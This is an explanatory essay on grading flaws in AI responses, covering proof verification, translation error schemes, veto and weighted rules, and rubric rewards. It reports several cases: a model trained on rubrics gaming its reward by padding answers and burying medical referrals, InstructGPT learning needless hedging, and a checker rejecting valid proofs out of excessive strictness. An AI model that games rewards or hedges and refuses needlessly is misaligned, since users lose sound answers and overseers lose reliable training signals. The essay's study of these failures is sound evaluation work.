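*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method without a confirmation step. A language model checks a proof several times, and the system rejects the proof if any check reports an error.

The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The version that worked best, called progressive verification, checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter. It rejects the proof after any round in which a check finds an error, so three rounds take at most seven checks. Shorter passages make the model look closely at details it might overlook in a full proof.

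The researchers compared the simplest version, which rejects a solution if any check reports an error, with majority voting on 300 graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. As the number of checks grew, the simplest version improved steadily, while majority voting barely improved. Huang and colleagues explain this with reasoning much like that behind the five-rater calculation.

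Progressive verification changed GPT-5-mini's results on the same 300 solutions as follows. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the first two rows.

| | One check | Progressive verification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Flawed proofs rejected | about 68% | 84.2% |
| Balanced score | 0.780 | 0.849 |

The 68% is calculated from the other two figures for a single check. The method caught about 16 more of every 100 flawed proofs but also rejected about 7 more of every 100 correct ones. It used 2.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. Twelve checks of the whole proof scored slightly higher, at 0.87, but cost five times as much as the progressive version.

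Surprisingly few correct proofs were lost. A single check rejected 7.7% of them, so seven independent checks with that error rate would have rejected 43%, but the actual figure was 14.3%. The comparison is rough because short proofs get fewer than seven checks and checking a passage differs from checking a whole proof. The checks probably also flagged the same proofs repeatedly, sometimes with good reason.

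Huang and colleagues read some of the proofs that progressive verification had rejected even though they were labeled correct in the dataset. They sorted the objections into critical errors that the dataset's graders had missed, minor errors that are easily fixed, and baseless objections.

| Objection | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
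| Minor error | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Baseless | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Proofs reviewed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The samples are small, and the researchers judged objections from their own method. Newer models have also replaced all four checkers. Even so, the difference between GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B is too large to attribute to chance.

A perfect confirmation step would remove 18 of the smaller model's 20 objections, which were baseless, but only two of GPT-5's 20. GPT-5's other 18 objections all point to something real, and half of them are minor. As checkers improve, then, the concern shifts from false objections to how to treat minor flaws.

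The minor errors shouldn't have led to rejections, because the checkers were instructed to accept a proof if it had only minor, easily fixable problems, such as a notational typo. In nine of the 20 cases, GPT-5 either didn't follow this instruction or rated the problem as more serious than the researchers later did. A developer who doesn't want minor flaws to decide a comparison probably can't rely on one sentence in the checker's instructions, and should have someone separately confirm that a flaw exists and how serious it is.

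A real error can leave a proof's result intact. GPT-5 rejected one geometry proof because a term had the wrong sign. Huang and colleagues agreed that the sign was wrong, but found that the mistake cancelled out before it could affect the point that the proof had to construct. The dataset's graders had given the proof all 7 points, and the researchers thought it deserved 5 or 6.

The study counts a proof as correct only if it received full marks, so a proof that lost one point over a small slip is in the same category as one that scored zero. Rejecting either improves the checker's results. A proof that scored 6 out of 7 counts as a failure even if every other attempt at the problem scored 2. The study is therefore good evidence for letting one checker establish that an error exists, but it can't show whether a minor error should decide a comparison between two responses.

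## Grading how serious a flaw is

If a rater scores a confirmed flaw 3 out of 5 for seriousness, a second rater can only agree or offer another number. Narrower questions work better because the second rater can answer each one separately, and if the two disagree, they can see what they disagree about.

1. Does the conclusion survive? With the flaw left in, an argument should still establish its conclusion, and instructions should still get the user what they asked for.
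2. Would the user act differently if they knew about the flaw? An answer can reach the right conclusion and still contain an aside that leads someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine.
3. Is the fix local, meaning that someone can correct the faulty part and leave the rest alone?
4. How often does the flaw matter, and what does it cost when it does?

A flaw is minor if correcting it would change neither the response's conclusion nor what the user does, and the grader can stop there. Otherwise, it is still minor if the fix is local and the user would make it before the flaw did real harm, or if the flaw affects few users and does them little harm. A flaw that meets none of these conditions is fatal.

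| | Typo in a comment | Wrong release year | Script fails on a space | Restore overwrites live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion survives? | Yes | Yes | Only for paths without spaces | No |
| User would act differently? | No | No | Yes, if a path has a space | Yes |
| Local fix? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often, at what cost? | Never matters | Rarely matters | Some users; minutes or months of work | Anyone who restores; all data since the backup |
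| Grade | Minor | Minor | Depends on the user | Fatal |

All four fixes are small. Repairing the restore command might mean changing one word, the name of the database it writes to. But the user discovers the mistake by losing the data, so the flaw isn't minor even though it's easy to fix. A small gap in a proof is less serious, because a reader who finds it can usually fill it before it harms anyone.

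### When the grade depends on the user

The bug in the backup script is minor for someone with a folder called "My Backups" who runs it by hand, sees an error message and puts quotation marks around the path. The bug is fatal if the same person schedules the script to run every night and never reads its error messages.

Suppose 15% of the people who ask for such a guide have a space in the path. If the script fails visibly and the fix takes ten minutes, users lose an average of 1.5 minutes each. If it fails unnoticed, and one affected user in twenty later needs the backup and loses 200 hours of work, the average loss is 1.5 hours per user (0.15 × 0.05 × 200), which is 60 times as much even though the bug is equally common in both cases.

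The prompt sometimes shows whether the flaw will affect the user. If the user mentions "My Backups", the 15% estimate becomes 100%. When the prompt doesn't show this, the grader should assume an ordinary range of users and write down that assumption. Two graders who reach different grades may then find that they disagree only about whether the script prints an error, which either can check by running it.

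### Fatal and recoverable errors in proofs

*AdvancedMathBench*, which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities released in July 2026, draws a similar line in mathematics. Experts marked the errors in 888 proofs that language models had written, for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. They used two grades:

- A fatal error invalidates the overall chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement is an example.
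- A recoverable error is a local problem that a small correction or an extra justification would repair without changing the main strategy, such as a slip in notation.

When an expert couldn't decide between these, or wasn't sure something was an error, the case went to further discussion and adjudication.

Some earlier datasets record only the first error in a proof. The researchers rejected this method because proofs by language models often contain minor slips before the fatal error. One of their examples is a proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 contains a recoverable error, a mix-up of two sign conventions. The fatal error is in step 9, which treats the only curve that passes a necessary test for being the shortest as the shortest, without showing that a shortest curve exists. An expert who stopped at the first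 error would have recorded the sign mix-up and missed the reason the proof fails.

The experts therefore recorded every recoverable error up to the first fatal one and could ignore anything later, since the proof had already failed. Graders of ordinary responses could use the same rule if they only need the worst grade. They should keep looking after finding the typo in the database guide, but could stop after finding the error that overwrote the database.

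The researchers then asked language models to judge the same proofs. Some results were:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the proofs, including most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting) rejected far more of the flawed proofs, but also about a fifth of the valid ones. These are hard cases, because the researchers had kept proofs on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated attempts.

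The researchers examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had rejected, and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness. The model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. It rejected one sound proof for using a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

Models that are better at mathematics also seem to grade more strictly. On 91 proofs of qualifying-exam problems, the models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models) and accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best at writing proofs, accepted only 53% of the valid ones. Huang and colleagues saw similar strictness in GPT-5.

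The figures for flawed proofs are harder to interpret because *AdvancedMathBench* counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors, fatal or recoverable. A model that noticed a slip in notation, judged it harmless and accepted the proof would be marked wrong. Some of Claude Opus 4.8's apparent leniency could therefore be sensible grading, but the published results don't separate the fatal errors it accepted from the recoverable ones.

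Of 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, 11 had a step that cited the wrong earlier step but were otherwise mathematically correct. Those errors sound recoverable. Another 51 contained an unjustified leap, which could be recoverable or fatal. The benchmark doesn't require models to say which errors are fatal, so it measures how readily they object to a proof but not how well they judge the seriousness of the errors they find.

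### How translators grade errors

Professional translation has a more detailed scheme. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is a framework for marking and grading errors that came out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for evaluating machine translation at Google. Their translators marked each error, gave it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and chose one of three severities:

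- Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader, because they change the meaning significantly or appear in a visible or important place.
- Minor errors don't mislead anyone, but a reader would notice them or find the text less clear or appealing.
- Neutral marks record a reviewer's preference and don't count as errors.

The severity and category together determine the penalty.

| Error | Points |
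|---|---|
| Passage too garbled for anyone to mark separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

The weights of 25 and 0.1 apply to particular categories of error and are not extra levels of severity. A punctuation error gets the 0.1 weight only when it doesn't change the meaning. If a translator drops the comma from "Let's eat, grandma", the error is major and gets a weight of 5. By the same reasoning, a typo in a command is more serious than a typo in a comment.

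Punctuation errors made up a fifth of the errors translators marked in the German translations, but less than 2% of the penalty points. Under a rule that lets any flaw decide a comparison, each of those errors could have decided one.

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. They chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings of translation systems against the ability to tell the systems apart, so the weight doesn't measure how much harm a major error does. The MQM standard recommends 1 for minor, 10 for major and 100 for critical errors. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10 for the same three levels.

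Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected raters of general-purpose translation to disagree about which errors are disproportionately harmful, since that depends on what the translation is for. Their reason applies less to the database guide, because the prompt says what the guide is for.

These schemes all add up penalty points, and none automatically fails a translation over one critical error. At the standard's recommended weights, though, a single critical error counts as much as a hundred minor ones. *REBEAL* (2026), which combines translation ratings from several years, scores critical errors as major.

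A newer scheme, Error Span Annotation, comes closer to an automatic fail. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators mark errors as major or minor and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. The only fixed penalty is a score of 0 for a translation in the wrong language or the wrong variant of a language.

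In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), about 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators gave these a 0, as instructed, and their agreement on scores for that language was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For nearly all other languages, agreement was below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The four language models in the study had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores.

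The many scores of exactly 0 probably inflate the agreement. Even so, people seem to apply a severe penalty consistently when the rule names the flaw in advance and they can recognise it. Developers could write a short list of such flaws for each kind of task. The list for database guides would obviously include commands that destroy the user's data. Developers would have to test whether an AI grader followed the list.

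### How far graders agree

Almaghout and colleagues also compared annotators who had marked the same translations independently. They used MQM ratings from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and Error Span Annotation from the 2025 conference. The scores below run from 0 for no matches to 1 for a perfect match.

| What two people matched on | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the same place | 0.51 | 0.45 |
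| A major error in the same place | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| A minor error in the same place | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| A passage with no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Much of the disagreement arose because the annotators often did not mark the same errors, rather than because they graded severity differently. Dividing the scores for major and minor errors by the score for any error gives a rough estimate of how often two people who marked the same place also gave it the same severity. They did so between 65% and 88% of the time in 2023, and between 51% and 71% in 2025. Two people choosing "major" or "minor" by tossing a coin would match 50% of the time.

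Confirming a flaw before grading it would remove disagreement about whether the flaw exists. Graders would still disagree about how serious it is, and by enough that one person's grade shouldn't settle a close case.

These results are also a problem for the any-flaw rule, which is supposed to avoid arguments about severity, because its users still have to decide whether a small imperfection is a flaw at all. In the 2023 data, annotators almost never agreed that a passage was free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that in long, nearly perfect translations, people often disagree about whether a subtle imperfection counts as a minor error. Agreement on error-free passages was much better in 2025, but in both years annotators agreed less on minor errors than on major ones.

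The AI annotators had even more trouble with minor errors than people did. In the 2023 data, their match with people was between 0.31 and 0.43 on major errors, close to the human figure of 0.45. On minor errors it was 0.12 to 0.17, about half the human figure or less. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, mostly running without extended reasoning, so stronger systems might do better.

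A few questions with definite answers are probably better than either a single score or a list of twenty categories. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the translators in Freitag and colleagues' study agreed more under MQM than raters who gave each translation a single score. But Almaghout and colleagues found that MQM's fine-grained categories were especially hard for people, and they suspect that the simpler scheme reduces disagreement.

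Graders may also be more consistent when they see both responses together. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) measures whether an annotator who marks an error as minor in one translation does the same when it appears in another. According to Almaghout and colleagues' summary of the paper, annotators agreed more and marked errors more consistently when they worked on two translations side by side.

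### Inflated, softened and middling grades

An objector who wins only if the flaw is fatal has a reason to exaggerate, and might say that a typo in a comment will make users distrust the whole guide. To detect this, developers can give a sample of confirmed flaws to graders who see the response and the evidence, but not the objector's argument or which side would gain. If objectors call 60% of the flaws fatal and these graders call only 30% fatal, the objectors' grades are too high. On a numerical scale, exaggeration should also produce a cluster of grades just above the cut-off.

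A gap alone doesn't prove that anyone is exaggerating on purpose, since GPT-5.5-xhigh was too strict about proofs even though it had no comparison to win. It is a better sign of exaggeration if an objector grades flaws as more serious when they stand to gain.

Defenders have the opposite incentive, to make flaws seem minor. Someone defending the restore command could truthfully say that only one word needs changing, which might lead a grader who stopped at the third question to call the flaw minor. Developers should record the grade before and after the defender replies, along with the reason for any change. A grade may reasonably fall because a test showed that the command asks for confirmation first. If grades often fall when the reply contains no new facts, defenders are getting them lowered by persuasion alone.

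*REBEAL* mentions that organisers of translation evaluations sometimes insert errors deliberately to see whether annotators notice them. Developers could also check the grading this way, by planting typos and destructive commands in otherwise sound guides and seeing how the grades change after objectors and defenders have argued. If destructive commands are then graded as minor, the defenders have too much influence, and if typos are graded as fatal, the objectors do.

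The design of the scale can also make grades unreliable. On a three-level scale, graders can choose the middle level whenever they are unsure or want to avoid an argument. Suppose two graders, without looking at the flaws, each choose the middle level 80% of the time and each of the other levels 10% of the time. They would still agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which might look fairly reliable to a developer who saw only that figure. A measure that corrects for chance would put their agreement at zero. If the developer planted typos and destructive commands as a test, most of both would get the middle grade.

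One remedy is to use a scale with no middle level. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses four levels and counts the lower two as minor and the upper two as major. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) has five levels, but reserves the lowest for "negligible or arguable errors", so graders can record a doubtful complaint without calling it moderate. Graders can also treat an "unsure" option that sends flaws to an adjudicator as a middle level, so developers should track how often they use it.

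The proportion of flaws at each level isn't very informative by itself. Freitag and colleagues' translators graded 12.1% of errors as major in translations from English to German and 46.7% in translations from Chinese to English, which was the harder task. Comparing graders is more informative if they grade the same flaws. The most severe of the six translators working from Chinese gave an average penalty of 6.27 points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they rated different mixes of documents and may have noticed different numbers of errors. With a fixed cut-off, such differences could make the result of a comparison depend on who graded it.

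## Choosing how much a graded flaw counts

After graders agree on how serious a flaw is, someone still has to decide how its grade affects the verdict. The any-flaw, threshold and weighted rules differ only in this step. Suppose response A has a demonstrated flaw and response B has none. Let h be the number of points by which A is more helpful than B when raters ignore the flaw, g the flaw's grade, and c the number of helpfulness points deducted for it.

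- **Any-flaw rule:** A loses, whatever h, g and c are.
- **Threshold rule:** A loses if g ≥ t, where t is the cut-off. Otherwise A wins if h > 0.
- **Weighted rule:** A wins if h − c > 0. If A has several flaws, c is the sum of their costs.

Suppose raters put A 4 points ahead of B on a ten-point scale, and a grader gives the four flaws in the database guide grades from 1 to 4. We can use the penalties Freitag and colleagues used for translation errors, which are 0.1, 1, 5 and 25. These numbers aren't authoritative for database guides, but they put the flaws in a sensible order.

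| Flaw in A | Grade | Cost | Any-flaw rule | Threshold at grade 3 | Weighted, A ahead by 4 | Weighted, A ahead by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a comment | 1 | 0.1 | B wins | A wins | A wins by 3.9 | A wins by 5.9 |
| Wrong release year | 2 | 1 | B wins | A wins | A wins by 3 | A wins by 5 |
| Script fails on a space | 3 | 5 | B wins | B wins | B wins by 1 | A wins by 1 |
| Restore overwrites live data | 4 | 25 | B wins | B wins | B wins by 21 | B wins by 19 |

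A loses all four comparisons under the any-flaw rule and two under the threshold rule. Under the weighted rule, it loses two if it leads by 4 points but only one if it leads by 6. The threshold and weighted rules therefore give different results only for the script, and only when A's lead is large enough to outweigh the bug. Under the threshold rule, A loses because of that bug no matter how much more helpful it is.

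The weighted rule can be harsher than the threshold rule when a response has many small flaws. Five wrong dates subtract 5 points, so A loses its 4-point lead, while the threshold rule doesn't count any of them. The threshold rule seems too lenient here, since five wrong dates would make most readers doubt the rest of the guide. But under the weighted rule, A would also lose over 41 typos in its comments, a 4.1-point deduction, even though readers could still restore the database by following the guide.

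Developers can combine the two rules. Response A loses automatically if it has a grade 4 flaw, and otherwise wins if h is greater than c. On a ten-point scale, a penalty of 25 for a grade 4 flaw already has this effect, but it is safer to state the automatic loss as a separate rule, because someone might later change the scale and forget why the penalty was 25.

### What each rule requires of raters

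Under the any-flaw rule, raters only need to know whether the flaw is real. Under the threshold rule, they also need to know whether it reaches the cut-off, but disagreeing about whether a typo is grade 1 or grade 2 doesn't affect the result. The weighted rule is the most demanding, because raters have to put numbers on both A's lead and how much the flaw counts, using the same scale.

These numbers will be rough. Suppose A's true lead is 4 points, but raters' estimates of it follow a bell curve around 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Under the weighted rule, A wins 93% of comparisons when its flaw is the wrong release year, 31% when it is the script bug, and essentially none when it is the overwritten database. The label in the script bug case therefore depends heavily on who does the rating.

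The threshold rule doesn't avoid this problem. If 70% of graders give the script bug a 3 and the rest give it a 2, A wins in about 29% of comparisons. Under this rule, the result depends less on raters' uncertainty about A's lead and more on their uncertainty about the grade. Under either rule, it makes sense to assign extra raters to the flaws near the boundary rather than to the typo.

Raters may find it easier to decide how much a flaw counts by comparing guides than by choosing numbers. Developers could remove steps from a flawless guide until raters like it exactly as much as the complete guide with the script bug. If the missing steps were worth 5 points of helpfulness, the bug takes away 5 points.

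### Veto thresholds in decision analysis

Decision analysts have used something close to the threshold rule for decades. Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, began developing the ELECTRE methods in the 1960s for choices with several criteria that are hard to convert into one another, such as the cost and safety of a building site. In these methods, one option "outranks" another if there is a good enough case that it is at least as good overall. It must be at least as good on enough of the criteria, and not too much worse on any one of them.

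In the versions with a veto, the analyst sets a veto threshold v for each criterion. A can't outrank B if

B's score on the criterion − A's score on the criterion ≥ v

however well A does on everything else. Suppose we score the guides from 0 to 10 on completeness and on how safe they are for the user's data, with a veto threshold of 6 for each. B scores 9 for safety. The guide that overwrites the database scores 1, so its deficit of 8 triggers the veto. The guide with the script bug scores 6, and its deficit of 3 does not.

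Unlike the threshold rule, ELECTRE doesn't make B the winner when A is vetoed, because B has to pass the same tests. If A scores 9 for completeness and B scores 2, the deficit of 7 vetoes B as well. Neither option outranks the other, so the analyst calls them incomparable. That fairly describes a choice between a dangerous guide and a nearly useless one, but an ordinary preference label requires a winner. Developers could discard the pair, but they would lose a label that would help train the model not to destroy data. For fatal flaws, it seems better to let the veto decide the comparison.

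A later version, ELECTRE III, lets opposition build up gradually. It is zero for deficits up to a lower threshold p, one for deficits of v or more, and in between it is

(deficit − p) / (v − p)

With p at 2 and v at 6, the script bug counts against A with a strength of 0.25, and the overwritten database counts with the full strength of 1. A gradual scale like this suits flaws whose grades are disputed, because a slightly harsher grade no longer changes the verdict by itself.

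### OpenAI's 2022 instructions

OpenAI's instructions to raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, fall between a threshold and a weighted rule. Raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when the stakes were low and one response was much more helpful and only slightly worse on those two.

The exception lets the guide with the wrong release year beat B. If its rival were instead another full guide, almost as good and with the right year, the lead would be too small for the exception, and the guide with the wrong year would lose. Under the threshold rule it would win, because a grade 2 flaw doesn't count at all. OpenAI's version seems better here, since a small error is a good reason to choose between two responses that are otherwise nearly equal. Its weakness is that each rater had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant.

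*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, also reports that the trained model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that this was difficult to say and listed factors that might affect the outcome. The researchers suspected that the hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", which the reward model picked up. The order of priorities in the final evaluations is unlikely to be the cause, because raters had put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. So a model can learn to hedge even when truthfulness has no formal priority, if raters reward cautious-sounding answers.

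OpenAI has since published the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, not how labelers should compare responses. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking counts needless hedging as a defect. It doesn't help much with the database guide, though, because it treats an answer as either right or wrong, and the guide is mostly right with one bug.

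### Adding up a checklist

More recent research lets particular flaws decide the training reward. Researchers write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for one prompt. A language model checks a response against it, and a formula turns the results into a reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Losing the reward therefore affects a response in much the same way as losing a comparison.

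Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a weighted average as one of their formulas:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9. The example rubrics give pitfalls a weight of −1, but in training the researchers worded them positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earned points by avoiding the mistake.

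One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. It has two essential criteria, one for the formula and one for a safe dose, plus three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. A long answer that got the dose wrong and everything else right would score 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. A short answer that met only the two essential criteria would score 2 / 5.3, or 0.38, though most patients would presumably prefer it because its dose is right.

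Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model without the pitfalls. It scored 37.2% on a set of 1,000 medical conversations, the same as the model trained with them. They suggest the language model that wrote the pitfalls may have failed to anticipate the mistakes that mattered. The test removed the criteria, so it doesn't show how a heavier penalty would have affected the score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly this kind of sum can go wrong. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, then measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is how well the answers meet detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is how well they meet criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1,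 but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two other language models, comparing the answers without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model's, in about 66% and 94% of pairs.

The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers traced this behaviour to the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore omit the key advice, mention one more item and still earn a higher reward.

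Giving the criteria different weights didn't fix this, and appropriateness stayed at 25.3, so adjusting the weights may not be enough to fix a weighted rule. The effect also depended on the task. In a comparison across four fields, the same kind of reward lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

### Losing the whole reward

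A veto stops a response from earning back what it lost. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and score each from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is a failure, and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 is partial success. The reward is

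reward = m × Σ wⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j. The multiplier m is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and 1 otherwise. (A second multiplier removes the reward for faults such as endless repetition.) Yu and colleagues added the veto because strong performance on additional criteria could otherwise make up for failing an essential one.

A rubric for the database guide might have two essential criteria, a working backup script and a safe restore command, each weighted 0.4, and an additional criterion, correct background facts, weighted 0.2. The guide with the typo scores 1, and the one with the wrong year scores 0.8. The script that breaks on a space might get half credit, so that guide also scores 0.8. The guide that overwrites the database scores 0. These scores are sensible because the essential criteria were chosen in advance.

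The veto could be much stricter than it looks, because Yu and colleagues first rescale the scores on each criterion to spread out the responses in a group. Suppose every response scores between 0.9 and 1 on an essential criterion, well above the pass mark used in the rescaling. A response that scored 0.9 is then rescaled to 0.5, which counts as partial success. If the same happens on a second essential criterion, that response loses its entire reward over two small imperfections, just because the other responses in its group were slightly better.

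A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious. With a weighted average, one mistake removes part of a response's reward, but with a veto, a mistake on an essential criterion can remove all of it. Yu and colleagues' judge matched the reference labels, which came from a vote of several stronger models, on 95.0% of criteria, but it matched them on every criterion for only 87.3% of responses.

The complete method beat training on checkable final answers alone, with average scores over 15 benchmarks of 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the criteria were written, checked and rescaled, and no experiment removed only the veto, so the veto's share of the gain is unknown.

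Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, also work with images, and attach the veto to pitfalls. Written out with the veto, their reward is

reward = v × (0.5 × answer score + 0.5 × rubric score)

The answer score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The rubric score is a weighted average over the positive criteria. The multiplier v is 0 if the judge finds that the response fell into a pitfall. Otherwise v is 1, including when the judge's output is missing or unreadable. The researchers worry that a single unsupported object or chart value can undermine an otherwise plausible response.

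Oddly, this means a pitfall can lower the reward more than breaking an essential criterion does. The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose violation makes a response "functionally useless", and a pitfall as a common mistake or hallucination. Yet a response that breaks an essential criterion loses only that criterion's share. With positive weights of 5, 5, 3 and 2, a response that failed a criterion worth 5 but reached the right answer would still get 0.83. A pitfall, which the rubric weights at only −1 or −2, would reduce the reward to 0. In effect, Tian and colleagues apply an any-flaw rule to a list of common mistakes, which may not be serious.

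The judge also doesn't see the image, only the response and the wording of the pitfall. If the pitfall describes the image wrongly, a correct response can lose all its credit. A veto this strong needs the same kind of independent check that confirmed objections go through.

Adding rubrics raised the average of four benchmark results from 66.25 to 67.74, and a more precise way of assigning credit within a response raised it to 68.04. Again, no experiment measures the effect of the veto on its own.

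Vetoes have another drawback in this kind of training. If 90% of responses to a hard prompt trigger the veto, then in 43% of groups of eight (0.9⁸) every response gets 0. None of them is above average, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if some responses were much closer to being right.

### Losing only part of the reward

A less drastic option is to let a serious failure override only one part of the score. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search or file management. It scores the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and its helpfulness separately, each from −1 to 1, and takes a weighted average. An agent that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score only on the affected part. With equal weights, a penalty of −1 on one part and perfect scores on the other three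 would give an overall score of 0.5.

Their experiments removed whole parts of the score, not the strict criteria, so they don't measure what strictness contributes. In the same experiments, fixed weights worked about as well as weights that a language model chose for each task, with differences of at most 3 points in safety and 1 point in usefulness. That is mildly encouraging for developers who want to set the penalties for flaws once and keep them.

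The method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into between two and five groups. In a medical rubric, these might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. The reward is

reward = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and sₖ is 1 only if all of them hold. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that voids the group's credit whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care.

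Grouping changes what the model gains by improving. Suppose a group contains three of a rubric's twelve equally weighted criteria. In a plain sum, meeting one more criterion is always worth 1/12 of the reward, or 0.083. In the grouped version, if the criteria hold independently, it is worth

3/12 × the probability that the other two hold

This comes to 0.20 if each of the others holds 90% of the time, and 0.01 if each holds 20% of the time. The model gains most by completing a group and almost nothing by mentioning one easy item in a group it otherwise fails.

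The group scores are still added together. If a rubric for the database guide had four equally weighted groups, one of them about restoring data, the guide that overwrites the live database would fail that group and could still score 0.75, while B's three vague sentences would probably score 0. Requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group is much weaker than a veto, and it wouldn't protect anyone from the restore command.

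Of these studies, only *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests vetoes separately from everything else. These are some of its results in medicine, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
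| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The failure clauses are the closest thing here to a veto, and they raised appropriateness by 2.3 points. The results with and without them varied by about 2.7 and 1.1 points, so the difference could easily be noise. The clauses clearly affected the reward itself, though. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered an answer's reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric and didn't lower it under the plain sum.

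Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers don't claim that the strict version is better. Having a judge read the whole checklist and give one score worked just as well, without a veto. In all of the better rewards, no criterion earns points by itself. Even these rewards left the model's appropriateness score well below where it started.

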